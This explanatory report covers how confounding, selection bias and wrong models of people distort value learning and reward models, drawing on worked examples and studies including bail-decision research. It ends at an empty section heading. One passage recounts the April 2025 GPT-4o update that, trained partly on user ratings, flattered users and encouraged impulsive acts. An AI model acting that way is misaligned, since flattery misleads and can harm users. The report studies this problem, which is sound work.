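# Confounding in learning human values from observed behavior

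## Values, behavior and confounders

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from records of what they did. A value learner takes in records of behavior, such as forum votes, chat logs or doctors' treatment choices, and produces a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or response a number for how much a person values it. Developers then train another system to produce outcomes that score well. This approach is appealing because, for many complicated tasks, it is very hard to write by hand a rule that reliably rewards the intended behavior. But people's behavior also depends on knowledge, constraints and circumstances that the records leave out. A learner that has only the records may wrongly attribute the effects of these factors to values, and more records of the same kind will not correct the error.

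### The records

Much of the data used to learn human values is web text that people have written and voted on in public. *WorldPM* (2025) collected posts from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, drew two replies to the same post at random, and labelled the reply with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. Earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) scored StackExchange answers by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of upvotes, rounding it, and adding a point if the person who asked the question accepted the answer.

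Engagement logs are a second source. They record what people do while using a product, including their clicks, copies, ratings and the next message they type. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 labelled exchanges from a public collection of conversations with language models and trained a scoring model on them, without paying anyone to compare answers. Their larger model trailed the best conventional model on a standard benchmark (86.0 against 95.1) but beat every conventional model on the hard part of another (69.7 against 62.8 for the runner-up). Logs of this kind therefore carry information about what people want.

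Researchers also use records of decisions that people made for their own purposes. Hospital data are the usual example. Researchers try to infer clinicians' goals from patients' vital signs and the treatments the clinicians gave.

All of these are observational data, meaning records of behavior in which nobody controlled who faced which options. In a chat log, the answer a user sees depends on the question, and the question depends on the user, whereas in an experiment a coin toss could decide which of two answers the user sees.

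A person's actions depend on their values, their beliefs, the options open to them, and the circumstances of the moment. The observed data include only the actions and some of the circumstances. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer some motive other than a wish for coffee, such as a fondness for walks.

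### From choices to numbers

To get from actions to values, the learner needs an assumption about how the one produces the other. The most common assumption is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality: people pick better options more often, though not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common language for many kinds of feedback. In its simplest form, the probability that a person picks option *c* from a set of options *C* is

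$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here *r* is the reward function and β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the highest reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person almost always takes the best option. The sum in the denominator runs over everything the person could have chosen, so the learner has to know or guess what the options were. This is trivial when the person is choosing between two answers shown on a screen. But when someone demonstrates a task, the learner typically assumes that the person chose among all possible ways of doing it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about this unobserved set can spoil the inference.

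With only two options, *a* and *b*, and β set to 1, the formula shrinks to

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons in 1952. It can also be inverted to calculate the difference in r from how often people choose each option. If people pick *a* over *b* with probability *p*, then r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A 75% preference gives a difference of ln 3, about 1.10, and an even split gives zero.

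Most reward models are trained using this equation. A reward model is a network that estimates the reward function for language model responses. Developers train it on pairs of responses where a person preferred one, adjusting it until the equation gives those preferences a high probability.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem starts from the behavior, say a driver's steering and braking over an hour, and searches for the reward function that would make those actions sensible. In the Bayesian version the learner begins with a prior belief over reward functions and updates it on every step of the record:

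$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

where *a* is the action the person took, *s* the situation the person was in, and the last factor comes from an assumption such as noisily rational choice. The *s* deserves attention. It stands for the situation as the learner has it on file, which may be a good deal less than the situation the person faced.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind being collected would determine it. Some aspects of values are never identifiable. For example, adding ten to the reward of every response to a given question doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, because they depend only on differences in reward. This ambiguity matters little when a system is choosing among answers to one question, since it needs only those differences, but confounding can make the differences unidentifiable too.

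### Experts and novices

Suppose half the users of an assistant are experts and half are novices. Experts ask technical questions and get long answers in 90% of their sessions, while novices get long answers in 10% of theirs. Experts approve 80% of long answers and 60% of short ones. Novices approve 30% of long answers and 50% of short ones. The log records the length of each answer and the user's verdict, but not who the user was or what they asked.

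In a thousand sessions, experts see 450 long answers and approve 360, and novices see 50 and approve 15, so long answers get 375 approvals out of 500, or 75%. Experts approve 30 of the 50 short answers they see, and novices approve 225 of 450, so short answers get 255 approvals out of 500, or 51%. If a coin flip decides the length instead, each group sees 250 answers of each length. Experts then approve 200 long answers and 150 short ones, and novices approve 75 long answers and 125 short ones. Long and short answers each get 275 approvals out of 500, or 55%.

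| | Sessions with a long answer | Approval of long answers | Approval of short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Novices | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Everyone, in the log | 50% | 75% | 51% |
| Everyone, with random assignment | 50% | 55% | 55% |

In the log, long answers have an approval rate 24 points higher than short ones, even though the average effect of length is zero. This gap is larger even than the one among experts, who prefer long answers by 20 points. If the learner treats each verdict as a two-option choice between approving and not approving, the equation above gives long answers 1.06 more reward than short ones. The inferred preference for length is stronger than that of either group, since the same calculation gives 0.98 for experts alone and −0.85 for novices alone.

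The reason is that long answers mostly went to people who approve of more things. Expertise is a confounder here, meaning an unrecorded factor that affects both the situation a person faces and how the person responds. (Statisticians use the word for recorded factors too, but an analyst can correct for those.) *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a similar case, in which medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers better than other people do. The paper points out that developers often invite this problem by letting the same people write the questions and judge the replies, and it sets out the causal assumptions under which such data would still be safe to use.

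The formal definition is stricter than the everyday one. If *A* is what the person faced and *Y*ₐ is how the person would respond to option *a*, there is no confounding given a set *S* of known facts when *Y*ₐ is independent of *A* among people who are alike in *S*. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) proposes that a confounder is any member of a set that meets this condition and has no smaller subset that does. In the example, expertise alone is such a set. Had the log recorded it, the analyst could have weighted the two groups' rates by their true proportions and found the right answer without an experiment, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The older textbook definition, a factor associated with both exposure and outcome, does not work because adjusting for some such factors creates bias where there was none. Recording more factors and adjusting for all of them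 is therefore not a reliable way to remove bias.

The analyst usually can't detect this confounding from the log. A second population of identical users who approve 75% of long answers and 51% of short ones would produce the same log as the first population of experts and novices. Yet randomly assigning answer length would give approval rates of 75% and 51% in the second population and 55% for both lengths in the first. The effect of length on approval is therefore not identifiable from the log, and ten times as many sessions would only give more precise estimates of the same two percentages. VanderWeele and Shpitser note that for the most part confounding is not testable without experimental data or strong assumptions.

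### Selection, and wrong models of the person

Epidemiologists distinguish confounding from other sources of bias. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, define confounding as bias from uncontrolled common causes of the exposure and the outcome. Selection bias, by contrast, occurs when the people or events in the analysis do not represent the ones the analyst wants to know about.

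For a value learner, selection mostly means that only some reactions leave a trace. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied answer as the joint result of two things: the user liked the answer, and the user acted on it. Say 60% of users like a certain code snippet and 60% like a certain piece of advice, but half of those who like the snippet copy it and only a tenth of those who like the advice do. The log shows copy rates of 30% and 6% for two equally welcome answers, and it would do so even if a coin had decided who saw which. Chat messages have the same defect. When Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Read naively, complaints outnumber praise seventeen to one. The likelier explanation is that people seldom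 thank a chatbot. (A strict epidemiologist might file the copying case under measurement error, because the log enters the silent admirer as a "no" and does not drop the session. The consequence for the learner is much the same.)

A wrong model of the person can mislead the learner about that person's values even with random assignment and a complete record of reactions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this misspecification and distinguishes it from the ambiguity that remains when the model is right. The learner may misjudge what people believe, as with the closed café, or what they are able to do. If it assumes that someone could have taken an action that was unavailable to them, it may conclude that they strongly prefer to avoid that action.

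A third source of error is a wrong assumption about self-control, as in a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it brings her one unit of displeasure, finishing it brings an unknown reward, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A perfectly rational Alice would write on the first day or never, but the simulated Alice waits until the last day. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort of writing it. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to weigh immediate displeasure far more heavily than later displeasure, never assigns such a high probability to that conclusion. This single simulation of an invented person shows that the same actions can support different conclusions about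 what someone values, but not how often real learners make this mistake.

A better model of people would help, but Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model will be entirely free of error, since a full account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology. The practical question is then how wrong the model can be before the inferred values become unreliable.

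These problems overlap. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to the rest. The dataset omits blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning may then assign Treatment B the higher reward and classify 25% of the doctors as acting suboptimally, although all of them chose correctly. A statistician could call blood pressure a confounder, because it affects both the choice of treatment and how well the treatment works, while someone modelling the doctors could describe the same omission as a mistake about what the doctors knew. This report therefore treats confounding in the strict sense together with selection and wrong models of the person, because in each case the learner attributes to values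 what came from something unrecorded.

### Prediction and action

Confounding need not cause prediction errors. If the assistant keeps the same users and habits, next month's log will again show 75% approval for long answers and 51% for short ones, and a learner can forecast those figures correctly without any record of expertise. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about imitation, where a system does not need a demonstrator's true preferences as long as the inferred ones help it copy the demonstrator. But a system meant to find out what people want has to infer their true preferences.

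Suppose the developer acts on the inferred reward and gives everyone long answers. The learner predicts 75% approval, but actual approval falls from 63% to 55%. Approval among experts rises slightly, from 78% to 80%, while approval among novices falls from 48% to 30%. The forecast was accurate while long answers went mainly to experts, but it fails once everyone receives them.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes between seeing and doing. The probability of an outcome among cases where an action happened to occur, P(y | x), can differ from its probability if someone imposes the action, P(y | do(x)). In the book's driving example, a human driver has two possible actions and always picks the one that suits what the car ahead is doing, so the driver always ends up at a good distance. The footage does not show whether the car ahead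 is slowing down, only that both actions lead to a good distance every time. A learner that treats these outcomes as the effects of the actions concludes that any policy will match the human. But a policy that always takes the same action keeps a good distance only half the time.

The effect is less clear-cut in real text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers whose truthfulness and obedience to instructions went together to varying degrees, then tested them on new answers, including some where the two no longer went together. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% on new examples like the training data and 57.8% on the others. With no correlation in training, accuracy still fell from 69.3% to 64.5%, so the correlation explains only part of the loss. The experiment also had no hidden differences between people, since a fixed formula supplied the preferences.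 As in the expert example, the error stays hidden on familiar data, where accuracy was only 1.7 points lower with the 0.9 correlation than with none. On the changed data it was almost seven points lower.

When people follow long plans, a learner can more easily predict their behavior without understanding their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 days out of 100 correctly. But it would wrongly predict that the person will carry on when a shortcut to the goal appears, and an assistant built on it might give the person more boring tasks. Their harder case is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well across many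 hypothetical situations but may still be false. No amount of observed behavior would correct it without a further assumption about addiction.

Companies act on inferred approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, whose training included an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, as one likely contributor among several changes that may have combined, so the episode does not isolate the effect of user feedback. Before the launch, OpenAI had run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different sets of users, and the users who tried the new model seemed to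 like it. If users are assigned to versions at random, such a test removes confounding in the strict sense, but it does not show whether people who approve of an answer are better off for having received it.

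## Unrecorded goals and circumstances

People usually have a goal when they use a chatbot. The log records the text and which answers they prefer, but not the goal. The goal affects the prompt they write, and therefore the answers they see. It also affects which of those answers they prefer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate this with two groups of labellers. One group wants to know whether an assistant is helpful, so it asks for help with ordinary tasks. The other wants to know whether the assistant is harmless, so it writes prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A refusal will usually annoy the first group and please the second. But the first group seldom writes prompts that lead to a refusal, so the log contains very little evidence of how that group would judge one. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, has this structure. Labellers judged half of it for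 helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the prompts in the two halves differ a great deal.

### Prompts and responses as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take their framework from the statistics of clinical trials. The "treatment" is the prompt *x* and two responses *y* and *y′* that a person sees. The "outcome" is the preference label *L*, which is 1 if the person prefers *y* and 0 if they prefer *y′*. The potential label *L(x; y, y′)* is the label a person would give if they saw that prompt and those responses. Each person has a potential label for every combination, but the log contains only the label for the combination they saw.

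The developer wants to know E[*L(x; y, y′)*], the share of the whole population that would prefer *y*. The log gives the share among people who happened to see that combination. Three assumptions make the two equal:

- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the one the person would give to the recorded texts. This fails if, say, the log stores a later version of the answer than the one the person judged.
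- **Unconfoundedness.** People's potential labels are unrelated to which texts they saw.
- **Overlap**, also called positivity. Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of turning up.

The argument then takes two steps:

$$E[L(x;y,y')] = E[L(x;y,y') \mid X{=}x, Y{=}y, Y'{=}y'] = E[L \mid X{=}x, Y{=}y, Y'{=}y']$$

The first step uses unconfoundedness. If what people saw is unrelated to how they would respond, those who saw this combination would answer like everyone else, and overlap guarantees that some people did see it. This step fails with the experts and novices. The second step uses consistency, because the potential label of the people who saw the combination is the one in the log. The left-hand side is the rate a developer would find by showing the combination to a random sample of the population, and the right-hand side is a rate anyone can compute from the log. The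 Bradley-Terry equation then turns that rate into a difference in reward.

If the log records the goal, the assumptions only have to hold among people who share a goal. But overlap becomes harder to satisfy, because people with each goal must sometimes see every kind of prompt, including kinds they would rarely write.

Public comparison sites only partly meet these conditions. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, the platform picks two models to answer it, and the visitor votes before learning which models they were (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The visitor's goal can't affect which models the platform picks, but it does affect the prompt. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar site run by the French government, whose users are volunteers who tend to be interested in AI already. It adds that people on such sites may write short prompts to test the models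 when they have no real task.

This confounding does no harm as long as the same kinds of people keep writing the same prompts for the same reasons. Problems arise when the learner applies what it learned from one group's prompts to another's. For instance, it might learn from programmers that terse answers are good, and then reward terse answers to someone worried about a diagnosis.

### Overlap in features

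A reward model must generalize, since almost every prompt it receives is new. Text data cannot literally satisfy overlap, because a log can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of a prompt and two responses, and often only one person judges each recorded combination.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore propose a weaker condition. Suppose a limited set of features determines how much a person values a response. Some belong to the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task. Others belong to the response in light of the prompt, such as its length and whether it is correct and follows the instructions. Suppose also that two texts with the same features always earn the same reward. They call this latent sufficiency. Overlap is then necessary only for combinations of features, because the learner can estimate how people would judge a new response from how they judged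 old ones with the same features.

The set has to include the prompt's features because they change what counts as a good response. A summary should be more concise than a short story, so a learner that ignores the type of task can't determine whether a given level of conciseness is good or bad.

The condition is weaker, but still hard to meet. Nobody has a full list of the features that matter, so a network has to learn them from the data. If it misses one, the estimates for the others absorb its effect. Some features also usually occur together. Complete answers are rarely succinct, and questions about work tend to get formal replies, so the log may contain hardly any exceptions.

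Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of this problem in an experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following. The answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer from 0 to 5 on several qualities. A formula generated the preferences, giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. The four training sets each had 15,000 pairs of answers and a different correlation between the two qualities. The learner, a small network on top of the open language model Llama-3-8B, saw the texts and the labels but not the scores. The hard test contained only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

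| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so a developer who used the dataset unmodified would be close to the case in the third row.

Only conflicting pairs, in which each answer is better on one quality, show how people trade one quality off against the other. When one answer is better on both, a learner predicts the choice correctly whether it weights the qualities equally or one to three. If the differences in score follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at zero correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the learner has roughly 2,200 useful pairs out of 15,000.

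More data would help here, unlike with the experts and novices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that every combination appears at least once in their training sets, so the reward is identifiable and the drop in accuracy is a statistical problem.

### When goals and prompts coincide

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment adds the confounding. It uses a version of HH-RLHF with added synthetic labels for how someone with the helpfulness goal would judge the harmlessness conversations, and vice versa. These labels let them vary how often a user's goal matched the type of prompt. At 50%, goal and prompt type are unrelated, as if the prompts had been assigned at random, while at 100% users write only prompts that match their goal, as in the original dataset. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the goals.

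The researchers compared three designs, all of which received the user's goal as an input. The base model adds the goal to its other inputs. The two-headed model first reduces each conversation to a set of features without using the goal, then passes them to one of two scoring networks, one for each goal. The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the goal from the features, and training adjusts the features to make that prediction fail. Goal and prompt type are correlated in the data, so features that predict the prompt type also predict the goal. The adversarial training is meant to remove the prompt type from the features and keep whatever affects the reward.

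| Goal matches prompt type | Base, mismatched | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

"Mismatched" examples pair a user with the type of prompt that user would not normally write. When goal and prompt type coincide completely, all three models score below 55% on these examples, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on matched examples rises slightly as the confounding gets worse. A developer who tested the adversarial model on new data from the same source would see 68.4% accuracy and have no reason to suspect a problem.

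The adversarial design helps most when confounding is strong but incomplete. It beats the two-headed model by 2.7 points at 80% confounding and 2.6 points at 90%. At 100% it is the worst of the three models by a small margin, which is roughly what the theory predicts. With no mismatched examples in training, each scoring network is trained on only one type of prompt, and no change to the features can supply the missing judgments.

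Even the successful rows warrant caution, for two reasons. The labels on mismatched examples are synthetic, so the test measures agreement with a simulated user. More seriously, every model in the experiment received the user's goal, which an ordinary log doesn't contain. Without that goal, none of the three designs would work as described. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this and suggest asking users for their reasons, or inferring goals from demographics and past conversations.

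Later work on the features themselves has mostly addressed misleading cues in the text rather than users' unrecorded goals. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) divides the hidden causes of a text into those that reflect real preferences and those that merely correlate with them, and proves that a learner can recover the first kind under certain assumptions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims to make reward models rely less on response length and style. A learner could discard every misleading cue in the text and still fail to identify the user's goal, because that goal is a fact about the user.

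### Averaging over people who want different things

Assigning prompts and responses at random would remove the confounding, but the learner would still have one reward function for people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the consequences. It defines "hidden context" as any information that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the labeller's identity and goal, and the day of the week if it affects the labeller's answers.

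They proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry equation ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. If *p(a, b)* is the share of comparisons in which *a* beats *b*, and there are *n* responses in the pool, then

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

which is the average rate at which *a* beats the other responses, up to a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparison of every pair, and a model free to give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response must equal its actual average win rate, since otherwise moving that response's reward up or down would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward. So whichever response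 has the higher actual win rate also has the higher reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red beats green in all five rankings and blue in two, for a total of seven wins. Blue has six wins and green has two. Red therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best.

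Putting these win rates into the Bradley-Terry equation gives red about 0.31 more reward than blue, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. No three rewards would reproduce all the win rates at once. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model can fit every individual and still fail to fit the population.

The result also depends on which options are in the pool. If the five people had compared only red and blue, the learner would have given blue 0.41 more reward than red. Their tastes are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from including green, which nobody ranks first. For language models, the pool depends on which systems wrote the responses and how developers sampled them, and Halpern and colleagues point out that it often contains many paraphrases of one answer. Adding more paraphrases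 can change the rewards of the other answers.

Borda count also doesn't directly account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. The developer asks them whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of value each because the information distracts them, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Including the information is worth 3.2 units per user on average. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the learner gives 1.39 more reward to leaving it out. If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that any method that turns comparisons into a single reward function gets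 the order of average values wrong for some population, even with unlimited data.

That proof assumes people always choose what they value more. When choices are noisy, frequencies carry some information about strength of preference, because people pick the better option more reliably when more is at stake. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far this helps. They let each person's values range from 0 to 1 and assumed noisily rational choice with reliability β. If each person makes only one comparison, then in the worst case the best achievable average value exceeds what any method delivers by a factor of at least

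$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

When β = 5, a person choosing between the best and worst possible outcomes picks the best 99.3% of the time. The factor is then about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. When β is close to zero, the factor approaches 1 because choice rates become nearly proportional to differences in value. The standard method's guarantee is worse than the best possible guarantee, by an amount that depends on how the developer selects the pairs. These are worst cases over every conceivable population, so they don't measure how much value is lost in a typical one.

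Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out which types of people the population contains. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from pooling single, anonymous votes.

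Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness half of the HH-RLHF dataset, one on the harmlessness half and one on both. They tested each on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer, by checking whether it scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. Labellers for the harmlessness half had been asked to reject such answers, but the combined model's training data didn't record which instruction each label was based on.

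Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a range of scores for each response. This gives a rough test for hidden context, because little is missing if the text accounts for most of the variation in scores. In one version of the method, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness half of the data, 77% in the harmlessness half and only 53% in the combined data. A developer can tell from a low figure that something is missing, but not what it is. In another version, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

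### Circumstances outside the learner's view

People may also react to something in the situation that the learner's inputs leave out. Latent sufficiency then fails, because two cases with identical inputs can deserve very different rewards.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran an early experiment of this kind with a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. They defined a true reward function, which depended partly on where the food ended up, and used it to generate preferences between pairs of the robot's attempts. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and trained the robot on the learned reward. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received all the information the preferences depended on, but only 4.0% of the time when the researchers withheld the information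 about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food.

The reward model put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which was one of its observed features. It also gave weight to a joint angle and two components of the arm's movement that had nothing to do with the true reward. The food, which the model did not observe, influenced many of the preferences, and the model attributed that influence to the observed features that correlated with it.

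For comparison, a robot with the same restricted view was trained on the true reward and succeeded 99.0% of the time, so it didn't need to see the food to feed someone. The missing information instead interfered with the learner's attempt to work out what the preferences were about.

The robot also often failed at this task in a run where every relevant feature was visible. The learned reward predicted 97.6% of unseen preferences correctly, but the robot succeeded only 60.3% of the time. Nearly all the training attempts had approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was good, so the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head. This is the overlap problem again, since the data contained few attempts that went too far.

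In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied a case where two features always occur together. In their simulation, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes, and in the training data the larger cube is always red. A learner can't tell from these comparisons whether size or color matters. An ordinary reward model scored 98% on similar data but 54% after the researchers swapped the colors. Adding a second task, in which the larger cube was always blue, raised accuracy on the swapped colors only to 60%. It reached 82% when each preference also came with a stated reason, "the cube is larger", and the training method used it. Giving reasons for just a quarter of the comparisons still produced 78%.

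Software generated those reasons, and they were always correct. Hwang and colleagues note that real explanations may be noisy or expensive to collect.

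## Decisions made on information the record lacks

Experts often base their decisions partly on things that nobody writes down. A doctor notices how a patient is breathing, and a judge hears how a defendant answers questions. A value learner with only the record must guess what else the expert knew.

Bail hearings are a well-studied case. Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Suppose the file points to a 60% chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and the judge releases the defendant anyway. In the simplest model the judge weighs two costs: *m*, the cost of releasing someone who then misses court, and *d*, the cost of jailing someone who would have come. If the judge puts the risk at *p*, release has the lower expected cost when

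$$p\,m < (1-p)\,d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{d}{m+d}$$

The fraction on the right is the judge's threshold. A learner that treats the file's 60% as the judge's own estimate infers that the threshold is above 60%. That would mean the judge considers an unnecessary detention more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed court date.

But perhaps the defendant's sister promised in court to drive the defendant to every hearing, and the judge correctly estimated the risk at 20%. The release then shows only that the judge considers an unnecessary detention more than a quarter as bad as a missed court date. Or perhaps the judge guessed 20% because the defendant was well dressed, which was irrelevant to the risk. The release would then imply the same thing about the costs, but this judge would have wanted a better estimate and might have decided differently with one. The judge may also have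 cared about something outside the model, such as the defendant's job, in which case *m* and *d* don't fully describe the judge's aims. The record would contain the same entry in all of these cases.

### Releases that look lenient

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to tell these explanations apart using 758,027 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Bail decisions suit this purpose because, under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return to court. The judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

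The researchers trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear in court from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They call this outcome "crime" for short, so their main New York figures are about missed court dates. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the algorithm predicted a failure rate of 62.6%, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, so any private information the judges used had not led them to a low-risk group.

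The judges could still have knowingly tolerated risk. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. New York assigns judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, the judge a defendant faces is close to random. Strict and lenient judges therefore hear similar cases. If they differ only in how much risk they tolerate, a stricter judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release.

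The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. These stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from there. The extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only 2.8 points of extra detention. A high threshold for detention would not by itself explain this pattern, which suggests that judges rank defendants poorly by risk.

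The comparison would be misleading if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks that don't appear in the file. The people they released would then be safer than people with similar files released by stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released. Its predictions also fitted the defendants released by stricter judges, so the researchers found no sign that the lenient judges had this skill.

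### Outcomes missing for the jailed

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) names this difficulty, which arises because the decisions under study determine which outcomes are recorded. Comparing strict and lenient judges, a method the paper calls contraction, avoids the problem because it only considers jailing more of the defendants who were released, whose outcomes are already recorded.

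Testing a rule that would release some defendants whom judges jailed requires outcomes that were never observed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. On that assumption, releasing people in order of predicted risk would cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by 41.9% with no more missed court dates. In a smaller national dataset of felony cases, where the outcome also included re-arrest, the corresponding reductions were 18.8% and 24.5%. All these figures come from simulations in which judges follow the rule every time.

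The researchers describe how private information could undermine the assumption. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos that the record doesn't mention, and never release a young defendant who has one. Say half of young defendants have tattoos, and 60% of these would miss court if released, against 10% of the others. The record then shows that 10% of released young defendants miss court, but 35% would if all young defendants were released. The tattoo is a confounder, and overlap fails because no tattooed young defendant is released.

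To see how much this could matter, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which every defendant jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. Under that assumption, the rule would still reduce missed court dates by roughly 14% (58% of its original gain) or the number of people in jail by roughly 19% (44% of its original reduction). Much of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whose outcomes are on record because judges had released them.

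### Goals the algorithm ignores

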